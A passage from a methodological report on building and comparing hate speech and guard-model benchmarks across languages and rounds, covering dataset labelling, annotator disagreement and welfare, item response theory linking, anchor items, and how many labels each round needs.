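Researchers tried to make the test sentences more colloquial by having a language model write new ones. Native speakers approved 83% of the sentences made from templates, but only 72% of a sample of the model's sentences. Many of the model's sentences did not test what they were supposed to. In Indonesian, only 47% matched the intended kind of statement.

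### Labelling real posts

Real posts contain local words and mixtures of languages that no template writer thought of. Muhammad and colleagues collected tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Somali, Swahili and Zulu. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral.

A random sample would have contained little hate, so the researchers searched for tweets by keyword. To find more keywords, they asked social media influencers to invite their followers to submit hateful words anonymously. Most of the Hausa tweets found this way were still neutral, because words like "aboki" are insults only in some regions. For several languages, native speakers therefore picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive before the main labelling began. In Twi, a Ghanaian language, they collected every tweet by hand, partly from public figures known for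 abuse, and only 180 of the 3,901 tweets were neutral.

The dataset is therefore good evidence of how people write abuse in these languages, but not of how common abuse is. It also cannot be used to rank the languages by difficulty. Given 20 labelled examples, GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 58 across the three classes in Hausa and 85 in Swahili, but the mix of tweets also differed between the two languages.

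For a benchmark of deployed classifiers, random real posts from the locale seem the best basis for the main score, because they are the kind of content the classifier will process. Locally written templates are a useful supplement for diagnosing why the classifier fails. Translated items are mainly useful for checking whether it treats the same content alike in different languages.

### UbuntuGuard: local topics in translated words

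Some recent benchmarks combine these methods. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. It started from questions that 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda had written for a Google project. The experts included health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that youth protects them from harm.

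GPT-5, not the experts, wrote the safety policies. For each question, it produced five to eight rules about how an AI assistant should respond in that country. Two other language models then wrote a pair of conversations for each question, one in which the assistant follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one of them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the African languages, and an automatic check discarded poor translations. Four volunteers, speakers of Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, each reviewed 20 items to set the pass mark for that check.

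All 435 Swahili test items passed, but only 98 of 388 Igbo items and 39 of 144 Nyanja items did. Abdullahi and colleagues left out an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because its results were so poor.

The guard models classified each conversation as breaking the rules or not. The table shows their F1 scores when the conversation and rules were both in English, when only the conversation was in an African language, and when both were in that language.

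| Guard model | All English | African conversation, English rules | All African |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

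If half of the conversations break the rules, a model that flagged every one would score about 67. In the last column, only DynaGuard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard clearly beat that. The first five models in the table apply fixed safety categories, which partly explains why most of them did badly even in English. The other three can follow user-supplied rules, so their drops in score are more informative. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost 14 points when the conversation changed language and another 30 when the rules did. A company that uses it in Nigeria would probably get better results by keeping its rules in English.

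DeepSeek-3.1, the best general language model in the last column, scored 98.4 in English and 80.6 in that column. Translation errors may explain some of these losses, since people reviewed only 80 translated items. The topics are African, but language models and Google Translate produced the wording, so the benchmark does not measure how guard models handle what people in these countries write.

### Rules taken from regulations

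Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *BABELSAFE* without translation. They collected 17 regulations and policy documents for 13 language settings and used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from each one in its original language. Language models then wrote requests and answers in that language, some of which break the rules and some of which only seem to. Five language models labelled the items, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. Human annotators who labelled a sample agreed with these labels 81.6% of the time.

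The documents regulate AI, not speech, and some are only drafts, such as a Turkish bill. Many of the rules concern matters like human oversight or the labelling of AI-generated content. The benchmark is therefore little help in determining what counts as hate speech in Turkey. The Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish rules all come from the same law, the EU's AI Act. The program derived 13 risk categories from it in Italian and nine in Spanish, so some apparent differences between countries come from the method.

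The largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.08 on requests that disguised a violation as ordinary professional business, while gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 0.84. The comparison is uneven because gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each request and Qwen3Guard did not. Still, the scores suggest that a test of whether a classifier applies a local rule is fair only if the classifier has been given that rule.

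### Strict rules or personal judgements?

Annotators will disagree about some items, whoever writes them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports disagreement on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a well-known English dataset. In 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Merging those two labels would settle these disputes but make the test useless to a platform that removes hateful posts and allows offensive ones.

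*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to handle disagreement between annotators. Under the "prescriptive" approach, annotators apply detailed written rules even if they disagree with them. Under the "descriptive" approach, they give their own opinions, and the dataset records how those opinions differ. In an experiment, 60 people labelled the same 200 tweets. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.7% of the time when they had detailed rules and 73.9% when they gave their own views. A short definition without detailed rules did not raise agreement, which was 72.5%.

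Written rules suit a platform that has to apply one policy to everyone. They also make the standard public, so people can challenge it. When annotators disagree, it is a sign that one of them has made a mistake or that a rule is unclear. But high agreement does not make a rule right, and whoever chooses the rule may do so without asking the people it affects.

Recording opinions shows which posts divide a community and preserves minority views. It is expensive because measuring opinion on each post reliably may take dozens or hundreds of annotators. Unusual opinions are also hard to tell from careless clicks. As a compromise, some researchers give annotators different weights but still produce a single label, an approach that *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) calls "weak perspectivism".

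The choice can change which classifier looks best. Suppose a southern Nigerian calls a northern trader "aboki" in a post. Six of ten Nigerian annotators find the post hateful, and the organisers' written rules also count it as hateful. One way to score a classifier against the annotators' opinions is the Manhattan distance, which *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) lists among the measures in use. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares for each label. If a classifier gives a 90% chance that the post is hateful, it is 30 percentage points too high on "hateful" and 30 too low on "not hateful", a distance of 0.6.

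| Classifier's score | Under the written rules, with a threshold of 0.5 | Distance from the annotators' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | Right | 0 |
| 0.4 | Wrong | 0.4 |

The classifier that scores 0.4 is wrong under the rules, but it is closer to local opinion than the one that scores 0.9. If the rules had treated "aboki" as an ordinary greeting, only the classifier that scores 0.4 would be right. The distance between a score and local opinion is a fair measure only for a classifier whose score is meant to predict what share of people would object, as Perspective's is. A classifier that outputs only yes or no can never exactly match the opinion of a divided community.

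Most users of a deployed classifier have to make a yes-or-no decision, so a benchmark's main score should probably be based on labels that follow written rules. Organisers could ask a larger group for personal opinions on a small sample of the same posts, to check whether the rules match the community's views. Publishing each annotator's rule-based label is useful but doesn't replace asking for opinions, because people who follow a rule are not giving their own view.

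### Whose view counts?

A majority vote among annotators can override the views of the people whom a post attacks. Suppose that a minority makes up 10% of a country, and that 90% of its members and 20% of everyone else find a post hateful. Only 27% of the country would call it hateful. If organisers choose three annotators at random, the chance that at least two belong to the minority, enough to decide the vote, is less than 3%.

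Letting only the minority decide creates other problems. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing a group's members with outsiders treats all members as if they thought alike, when they may disagree about who can use a reclaimed slur and how. In an ethnic or political conflict, both sides may be targets, and each may see the other's slogans as hate.

Organisers can avoid treating one group's labels as the correct ones by recruiting enough people from each main group and reporting the classifier's errors against each group's labels. If a classifier misses 20% of the posts that southern Nigerians consider hateful and 50% of those that northerners do, one combined figure would hide the difference. Where the groups broadly agree, the extra work costs money but does no harm. The written labelling rules should also state who approved them and which groups objected.

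### Recruiting and protecting annotators

Researchers still create most of these datasets themselves. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that community volunteers and crowd workers made only a small share, and that eight of the 51 benchmarks described their annotators' backgrounds. Checks by the groups concerned are often informal. The original *HateCheck* (2020) checked whether its sentences with reclaimed slurs were realistic by asking members of those groups whom the researchers knew personally. All the sentences passed, but researchers' acquaintances may not be typical of their communities.

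Activists and students are easier to find than market traders or pensioners, and activists often know the subject well. Organisers could reach a wider range of people by collecting words separately from labelling them. Anyone can submit an insult anonymously in a minute, as the influencers' followers did for *AfriHate*, while labelling requires training and time. For the labelling panel, organisers could set quotas for region, age, religion and education, and recruit through local radio stations, trade unions or religious groups as well as universities.

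Online labour markets are a poor substitute for local recruitment in many places. Muhammad and colleagues found too few speakers of African languages on the usual sites, so they trained native speakers themselves and appointed a lead for each language. Zhao and colleagues recruited online and selected people by first language, but someone whose first language is Turkish may live in Berlin and not know which insults are current in Ankara.

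Even careful recruitment can produce a small panel. *AfriHate* had 3 to 11 annotators per language, with 3 for Hausa. If all three came from the north, they might well have read "aboki" as "friend" every time and agreed perfectly.

How organisers select posts affects how much abuse annotators have to read. An annotator who labels 20,000 random tweets, 0.7% of them hateful, reads about 140 hateful tweets and others that are merely offensive. The three Twi annotators each labelled a set in which 3,721 of 3,901 tweets were hateful or abusive. Annotators need shorter shifts and more breaks for datasets like this one, and for adversarial rounds, than for random samples.

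Muhammad and colleagues paid more than the minimum wage, let annotators quit at any time, and invited them to get in touch if the work distressed them. These are sensible minimum conditions, but the right to quit does little to protect annotators who would lose their pay for work already done. Only 17 of the 51 benchmarks in the audit had any published information about pay.

Annotators may also need protection from other people. If a panel has three members and the organisers publish each one's age, sex and home town, neighbours may be able to work out who labelled a politician's post as hate. Organisers can instead describe the panel as a whole, and release individual labels under code numbers with no more personal detail than each annotator has agreed to share.

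## How can results from different rounds be compared?

Each round uses new posts, and may also use new annotators, revised labelling rules or an updated classifier. Any of these can change the score. In the invented example below, a company has replaced its classifier since last year, and the organisers have run both versions on both years' posts. The scores are F1 on hateful posts, which make up the same share of both test sets.

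| | Last year's posts | This year's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| New version | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The old version would have scored 0.72 on this year's posts and the new version scored 0.77, so the update raised F1 on them by 0.05. Comparing only each year's current version would hide this improvement, because F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.77, which suggests that the classifier got slightly worse. The posts have become harder, at least for the old version, which scores 0.08 lower on this year's posts than on last year's. The new version scores only 0.01 lower, perhaps because its developers trained it on more recent posts. How much harder one test set is than another therefore depends on the classifier.

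If nobody had archived the old version, the 0.72 would be missing. From the other three scores, the update would seem to have made the classifier 0.02 worse and the posts to have become 0.01 harder, so a user might wrongly regret updating. Losing last year's posts would do less damage, because the organisers would still know which version is better on current posts. They would not know that the new version does slightly worse on older ones.

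Changes in the labels can also affect the score. Suppose the organisers revise their labelling rules, and this year's annotators relabel last year's posts under the new rules. If the old version's F1 on those posts drops from 0.80 to 0.77, then 0.03 of its total fall of 0.08 comes from the labels and 0.05 from the new posts. The organisers can calculate this from the classifier's stored answers, and relabelling a random sample of last year's posts is enough for an estimate.

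### What to keep from round to round

The old version in the table is a reference classifier, which organisers archive and run unchanged in every round. Its answers may still change if the software used to run it changes. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that the same language model can give different outputs under different software, even when the settings nominally match. Organisers should therefore archive the software along with the classifier.

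Anchor items are test items that organisers keep from round to round. Exam boards depend on them because it is rarely feasible for every candidate to answer every question, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains. People also remember questions, so boards have to change most of them between sittings, as *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes. An archived classifier avoids both problems because it can answer every item from every round and taking a test does not change it.

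Anchor items are most useful when nobody can run an old classifier any more. After Perspective closes, organisers who have stored its answers to 1,000 posts can still compare it with a classifier released in 2028 by running the new classifier on the same posts.

For living benchmarks such as HELM, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set, a collection of texts used to check whether an online classifier has changed. The maintainers should re-score the control set each time they add a model. If the scores have changed, they should re-score every earlier model. Where they can't, they should mark the old result as outdated or remove it from that version of the benchmark.

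When researchers are testing the online classifier itself, the control set shows whether this year's and last year's results come from the same version. It should cover many topics and languages. A control set made only of insults, for example, would have missed GPT-4.1's sudden refusals to repeat pages about Israel.

### Putting two rounds on one scale

Reference classifiers show how much harder the new posts are, but a fall in percentage points is an awkward measure of this. A classifier that catches 99% of hateful posts has little room to improve, while one that catches 50% has plenty. Test designers often use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. The simplest is the Rasch model. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, apply it to language models.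 It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the classifier's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both measured in logits. If they are equal, the classifier has a 50% chance of being right. If ability is one logit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is two logits higher, 88%. A tester can convert a probability P to logits by calculating ln(P / (1 − P)).

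A classifier can catch more hateful posts just by flagging more of everything, so organisers should estimate each classifier's ability separately for hateful and harmless posts. The invented example below shows the share of hateful posts that three reference classifiers and one deployed classifier caught in each of two successive years.

| Classifier | Last year | This year | Change in points | Change in logits |
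|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 60% | 45% | −15 | −0.61 |
| Reference B | 70% | 56% | −14 | −0.61 |
| Reference C | 85% | 76% | −9 | −0.58 |
| Deployed classifier | 80% | 74% | −6 | −0.34 |

Each reference classifier lost about 0.6 logits, although they lost different numbers of points. Since none of them changed, the organisers can treat this year's posts as 0.6 logits harder. The deployed classifier fell 0.34 logits, from 1.39 to 1.05, so it gained 0.26 relative to the reference classifiers. Adding this gain to last year's 1.39 gives a linked score of 1.65 logits, or about 84%, which estimates what the classifier would now score on last year's test.

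The calculation treats all posts in a round as equally difficult. A full analysis estimates each post's difficulty, which gives a more accurate result when difficulties vary widely. The gain of 0.26 logits could be due to chance if the sets contain too few hateful posts.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Someone has to choose a starting point. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a similar model to place 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, and set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. Their model also includes a slope for each benchmark, so they set WinoGrande's slope to 1 to fix the size of the unit. Without these choices, the same AI model's ability could have a different value each time they added data.

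Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe an AI model's abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. Hate speech classifiers also differ in their strengths, as the results on romanised Hindi showed, so organisers should keep a separate scale for each locale.

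The many-facet Rasch model, an extension of the Rasch model described in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), can help when the annotators change. It adds terms for other influences on a result, such as how severe each rater is. Suppose last year's panel called 10% of a shared set of posts hateful and this year's panel calls 14% of them hateful under the same rules. This year's panel is then about 0.38 logits stricter. If the rules have changed too, the shared posts alone are not enough to separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new annotators. Some annotators would have to label posts under both sets of rules.

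### Reference classifiers also become outdated

The deployed classifier missed 20 of every 100 hateful posts last year and misses 26 this year, so the linked score of 84% should not reassure its users. Reference classifiers may do badly on new posts because people have invented insults that none of them learned in training. Re-testing is meant to detect this decline, but the correction treats it as the effect of a harder test and removes it. If the deployed classifier had also lost 0.6 logits, its recall would have fallen from 80% to 69%, but its linked score would have stayed at 80%.

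The choice of reference classifiers can reverse the result. Suppose the organisers also run several classifiers that developers trained last month, and these score only 0.1 logits lower on this year's posts than on last year's. Relative to them, the deployed classifier has dropped by 0.24 logits, which gives it a linked score of 76%. It has improved relative to the old classifiers but declined relative to the new ones, so a published linked score should name the reference classifiers used to calculate it.

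To help explain why the reference classifiers declined, the organisers could ask native speakers who had no part in the labelling to judge a sample of posts from each round. If they recognise about 92% of the hateful posts in both years, the new posts are no harder for someone who knows the language, and the reference classifiers have probably become outdated. If their results also fall, the new posts may be more ambiguous or the labels less reliable.

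Organisers should publish the raw score as well as the linked one. A moderator needs the raw score to know how much hate the classifier misses now. To find out whether an update helped, a developer needs to compare it with the previous version on the same posts. The linked score is most useful for comparing classifiers tested in different years, but an improvement in it does not mean that users are better protected.

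### Anchor items that leak or change meaning

Anchor items can become unreliable for comparing rounds if they leak into training data. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of new hateful posts and has memorised the labels of half the anchor items will be right on about 90% of the anchors. Organisers who trusted the anchors would conclude that the new posts were 0.81 logits harder, although the difference came entirely from memorisation.

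To detect a leak, testers can run reference classifiers built before developers could get the anchors. If those do equally well on the anchors and the new posts, while recent classifiers do much better on the anchors, developers have probably trained on the anchors. Keeping anchors private and replacing some each round reduces the risk, but to test an online classifier, testers have to send the provider the text of every item.

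The meaning of an anchor can also change. "Nothing but gammon at the golf club" might once have been a complaint about the food, but since "gammon" became a political insult, it could equally be an insult to the club's members. An archived classifier gives this post the same score every year, so re-running it won't detect the change. The organisers can detect it by having current annotators relabel the anchors, or by looking for items that newer classifiers get wrong unexpectedly often.

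The table uses five invented harmless posts to show how the comparison with newer classifiers works. In each round, the organisers estimate each post's difficulty from the results of the classifiers then available, and set zero on the scale at those classifiers' average ability.

| Anchor post | Difficulty last round | Difficulty this round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a football team | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
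| Swearing about a late bus | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Complaint that quotes a slur | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Review of a violent film | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| "Gammon" at the golf club | −0.8 | 0.2 | +1.0 |

Four posts became about 0.5 logits easier, which suggests that this year's classifiers are about 0.5 logits better. The "gammon" post became harder. If the organisers averaged all five changes, they would estimate an improvement of only 0.2 logits. This one bad anchor would shift the link by 0.3 logits, which is more than the deployed classifier's gain in the earlier example.

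When a post stands out like this, people should read it. If current annotators now consider it hateful under the rules, the organisers can correct the label and treat it as a new item. If they still consider it harmless, newer classifiers are misclassifying it, and the post should stay in the test but can no longer serve as an anchor. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need results for individual items to diagnose problems with benchmarks. Nobody could identify the "gammon" post from average scores alone.

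Duolingo does this kind of screening for its English exam. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, linked four quarters of results, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. They first discarded anchors whose estimated properties were unstable. They then calculated a provisional link, removed the worst-fitting 10% of anchors, and recalculated it, up to five times. The final link used a method that limits the influence of any remaining odd items. They repeated the linking for 200 plausible sets of item properties per quarter, so that the results reflected uncertainty in the link.

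The difficulty estimates from linking separate quarters correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all four. This is good evidence that the two methods give nearly the same answer. It is weaker evidence that the items kept their meaning, because both analyses used the same responses.

Jewsbury and colleagues say that it is neither realistic nor necessary for every anchor to stay exactly the same, as long as the anchors are stable as a group. That condition may fail for hate speech. If most of the anchors contain slang and the slang changes together, screening could remove the few stable posts and keep the ones that changed. Organisers can reduce this risk by using different kinds of posts as anchors and having people relabel them regardless of the statistical results.

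### Items that are harder in one language

Translation can make a test item harder, so translated items are not always reliable anchors for comparing languages. For example, a classifier that flags HateCheck's Malay phrase for "die forever" as a death wish may be no worse at Malay than at other languages.

Test designers look for items with unusual results in one language by comparing each item with the rest of the test. Suppose that 70% of classifiers get an item right in English and that, on the other items, classifiers are on average 0.5 logits worse in Malay. About 59% of them should then get the Malay version right. If only 20% do, Malay speakers should check the wording and the label. If the translation is bad, the organisers should correct or drop the item. If it is an ordinary Malay sentence that most classifiers misunderstand, that is a good reason to keep it, because removing every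 item with an unusual result would also remove evidence of bias.

This method cannot detect a problem that affects all the items equally. If every Malay translation is unnatural, the classifiers' average result in Malay will be lower, but no single item will stand out. The 0.5-logit gap could therefore come from the translations, the classifiers or both. A test of native speakers would help here, as it did with the doubtful French labels in the comparison with guard models.

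For these reasons, linking results from successive rounds within one locale is safer than linking results from Kenya to those from India, or English to Malay. To compare locales, organisers can report how much worse classifiers do than local people, along with error rates and results adjusted to a common prevalence.

### Adding new items without changing old results

When organisers add a round, they could estimate all the abilities and difficulties again from the combined data. But this would change the results they had already published. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, tested an alternative called fixed-parameter calibration:

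1. Run a group of reference models on the first dataset and estimate the properties of each item.
2. Choose a small set of representative items as anchors, and fix their properties permanently.
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate its items' properties from the reference models' answers while keeping the old anchors fixed. Then choose anchors from the new dataset as well.
4. Run each new model on the accumulated anchors only, and use its estimated abilities to predict its score on everything.

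Their statistical model is more flexible than the Rasch model because it allows for several kinds of ability and for items that differ in how well they distinguish strong models from weak ones. With 100 anchors per dataset, its predictions were within 2–3 percentage points of the full scores on average. The table compares rankings based on these predictions with rankings based on the full scores, for two collections of general knowledge and reasoning tests. "Random" means a model's average score on randomly chosen questions, with no statistical model.

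| Questions per dataset | Leaderboard (395 models): random | Leaderboard: fixed-parameter | MMLU (428 models): random | MMLU: fixed-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The method helped most on the leaderboard with few questions. On MMLU, a random sample of 25 or more questions ranked the models as well as the method did. Some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions, so 100 anchors would include every question in those subjects. Re-estimating everything gave nearly the same rankings as fixed-parameter calibration, so keeping the old results unchanged lost little accuracy.

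Habba and colleagues found substantially larger errors when they chose as anchors the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones than when they chose questions with a wide range of properties. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also notes that items nearly every model passes or fails contribute little. For hate speech, this suggests keeping anchors of many kinds and levels of difficulty, not just the slurs that divide classifiers most clearly.

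Habba and colleagues imitated the growth of a benchmark by adding existing datasets in random order, so no item changed meaning and the experiment did not test the effect of language change. Fixing each anchor's difficulty is riskier when the anchors contain slang. A link based on the whole set of anchors can still work if a few of them change meaning, but a fixed difficulty for "gammon" would be wrong once the word's meaning had changed. Organisers who fix difficulties still need to relabel the anchors and remove the ones that have changed.

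### How many classifiers does a link need?

Habba and colleagues found that the method became reliable on the leaderboard with about 100 reference models, while 25 gave unstable results. For MMLU, 25 were enough. They conclude that accurate predictions require at least dozens of reference models, which a hate speech benchmark may not have. *Hatevolution* tested 20 models in English, and a language such as Twi has far fewer suitable classifiers.

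The difficulty of an individual post is hard to estimate with only a few classifiers. Nine classifiers that each answer once can give only ten possible totals, from none right to all right. In the Rasch model, posts with the same total get the same estimated difficulty, and a post that all nine get right or all nine get wrong has no finite estimate. Nine reference language models were enough for Wang and colleagues partly because they ran each model 40 times on every item and counted how often it passed. Repeated runs don't help with an ordinary downloaded classifier, which gives the same answer every time.

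A classifier's score contains more information than its yes-or-no decision. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that combines the probabilities some models provide with the right-or-wrong answers of others. This method could make better use of a small group of classifiers. But scores from different classifiers are not always comparable, as Perspective's unusually high German scores showed. Organisers would have to check that a score of 0.8 meant roughly the same thing for each classifier.

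Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. Traditional tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Standard software also failed to produce an answer on four of the six large benchmark collections in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a faster method. Organisers might add models by training more reference classifiers themselves, but twenty versions of RoBERTa, for example, would have similar abilities and make many of the same mistakes.

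A small benchmark can avoid most of these problems by comparing only the reference classifiers' average results, as in the example with the 0.6-logit fall. This assumes that the new posts lower every classifier's score by the same number of logits. They may instead spread the classifiers further apart or bring them closer together. The relationship would then be

new score = α + β × old score,

with both scores in logits. If β is 1, every classifier moves by the same amount.

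A wrong value of β matters most for classifiers far from the average. Suppose the reference classifiers' average falls from 73% to 60% (from 1.0 to 0.4 logits) and the true β is 1.2. A classifier that scored 95% last year should score about 94% this year. If the organisers assume that β is 1, they will expect 91% and mistake the difference for a real gain of about 0.39 logits.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, calculated how many systems testers need to detect this kind of stretching. One example used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete half the time. For the seven systems with results on both the old and new versions of METR's test, the estimated slope was 1.21 in logarithms of task length, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. For six systems that had taken both MMLU and its harder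 successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in plain percentages, so whether the scale seems to have stretched can depend on the units.

With six or seven systems, Costa found an 80% chance of detecting a change in slope only if the change was at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% change would take 31 common systems for the METR comparison and 23 for the MMLU one. These figures assume that the additional systems would have the same spread of scores and amount of noise. Costa points out that deliberately choosing systems from across the range can considerably change the number needed. Hate speech classifiers may be more or less noisy than these systems, so the figures are only a rough guide.

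With five reference classifiers, organisers would have little chance of noticing a 10% change. They can still publish a linked score for a deployed classifier whose results fall within the range of the reference classifiers, if they say they assumed an equal shift. For a classifier well above that range, they should publish only the raw score and comparisons on the same posts.

### When to start a new series

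Some rounds are too different to link. Zhu and colleagues recommend running the same systems on the old and new versions of a benchmark and comparing how their scores change. If the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking stays stable, the maintainers can present the versions as one linked series, with the evidence for the link. Otherwise, they should treat the versions as separate tests.

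The example at the start of this section fails that check. The old version lost 0.08 and the new version lost 0.01, and their ranking reversed. Two classifiers are too few to draw a conclusion from, but if others showed the same pattern, no single correction would put both years' scores on one scale. Comparing the two versions on this year's posts would still be valid.

If people overlook a change of scale, they can mistake it for a change in the model. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found that the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had changed scale at least five times while keeping the same name. The changes came in September and October 2025 and in February, July and October 2026. Zhang, Zhang and Xu compared the same models' scores before and after each change, and found that the typical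 score afterwards was between 56% and 88% of the earlier one. At 56%, an unchanged model's score would fall from 60 to about 34.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced some of these changes. In June, it said that version 4.1 would upgrade three tests, remove one and change the weights. In August, it reported that new grading models had raised scores slightly. In September, it listed two new tests and removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become too easy. Some of the shifts that Zhang and colleagues found in July and October 2026 may come from these revisions. But anyone who copied scores labelled only "Intelligence Index" into one chart would have combined different scales.

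Zhang and colleagues could repair the series because hundreds of models had results on overlapping sets of tests. When a test's scores shifted for most models at once, they treated it as a new test from that date. They then estimated the abilities of 733 model versions from 40 such tests, with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o fixed at zero. As a check, they linked the published index directly, using the models that appeared before and after each change of scale. The two methods ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. A hate speech benchmark with ten classifiers would have much less overlap.

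If results from two rounds can't be reliably linked, it is better to leave a gap between them than to connect them with a misleading line. For example, Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of AI models keeps the scores for each version of the Artificial Analysis index separate. If a model has a score for version 4.3.2 but not for version 5.0, the gallery lists its version 5.0 score as "N/A".

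## How many labels does each round need?

Repeating *HateDay* would take 720,000 labels a round, since three people would have to label every tweet in 12 samples of 20,000 tweets each. Four rounds a year would take nearly 2.9 million labels. Many of the resulting scores would still be imprecise, because recall depends only on the hateful posts, and a random sample contains few of them.

### The arithmetic of rare categories

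If a classifier has a recall of r on a sample with h hateful posts, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / h).

At a prevalence of 0.7%, a random sample of 20,000 posts contains about 140 hateful ones, so an estimated recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the sample contains about 40 hateful posts and the margin is about 15 points.

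A comparison between two rounds is less precise still, because both scores have errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from r₁ to r₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each round needs about

h = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

hateful posts. For a fall from 60% to 50%, that comes to 385.

| Prevalence | Hateful posts in 20,000 | Margin for a recall of 60% | Chance of detecting a fall to 50% | Random posts per round for an 80% chance |
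|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (India) | 340 | 5 points | 75% | 23,000 |
| 0.7% (average) | 140 | 8 points | 39% | 55,000 |
| 0.2% (Kenya) | 40 | 15 points | 15% | 193,000 |

With 20,000 posts per round, organisers would probably miss a ten-point fall in a locale with average prevalence, and would almost certainly miss one in Kenya.

Measuring precision takes fewer labels than measuring recall. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags about 510 of 20,000 posts at average prevalence, which is enough to estimate its precision to within 4 points. Organisers can also measure precision by labelling only a sample of the flagged posts. Recall needs more labels because the hateful posts that a classifier misses are scattered among thousands of harmless ones.

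Comparing two versions of a classifier on the same posts also takes fewer labels, since a hard sample affects both versions. Suppose 12.5% of the hateful posts are caught only by the old version, and another 2.5% only by the new one. About 110 hateful posts are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point difference, instead of 385 in each of two separate samples.

Organisers can also reduce the number of labels by having one annotator read all 240,000 posts in a round and pass anything that might be hateful to two others. If that were 3% of posts, the round would take about 254,000 labels, compared with 720,000 if three people read every post. But nobody would catch the hateful posts that the first annotator missed, so the other two should also read a random sample of the posts that the first one considered harmless.

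### Sampling more heavily where hate is likely

In a random sample, most labels go to posts that nobody would mistake for hate. Organisers can instead label more of the posts that classifiers score highly or disagree about, then weight each labelled post to undo the imbalance. A post that had probability p of entering the sample counts as 1/p posts.

In the invented example below, organisers have a million posts from one locale. They split the posts into those flagged by at least one of several classifiers and those flagged by none, then label 5,000 from each group.

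| Group | Posts | Labelled | Hateful posts found | Each counts as | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one classifier | 50,000 | 5,000 | 630 | 10 | 6,300 |
| Flagged by none | 950,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 190 | 760 |

One of the classifiers caught 420 of the 634 hateful posts in the sample, or 66%. That figure is too high because the sample contains too few of the posts that every classifier missed. Weighting the sample to correct for this gives an estimate of about 4,200 of 7,060, or 59%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. A purely random sample would need about 27,000 posts for the same margin.

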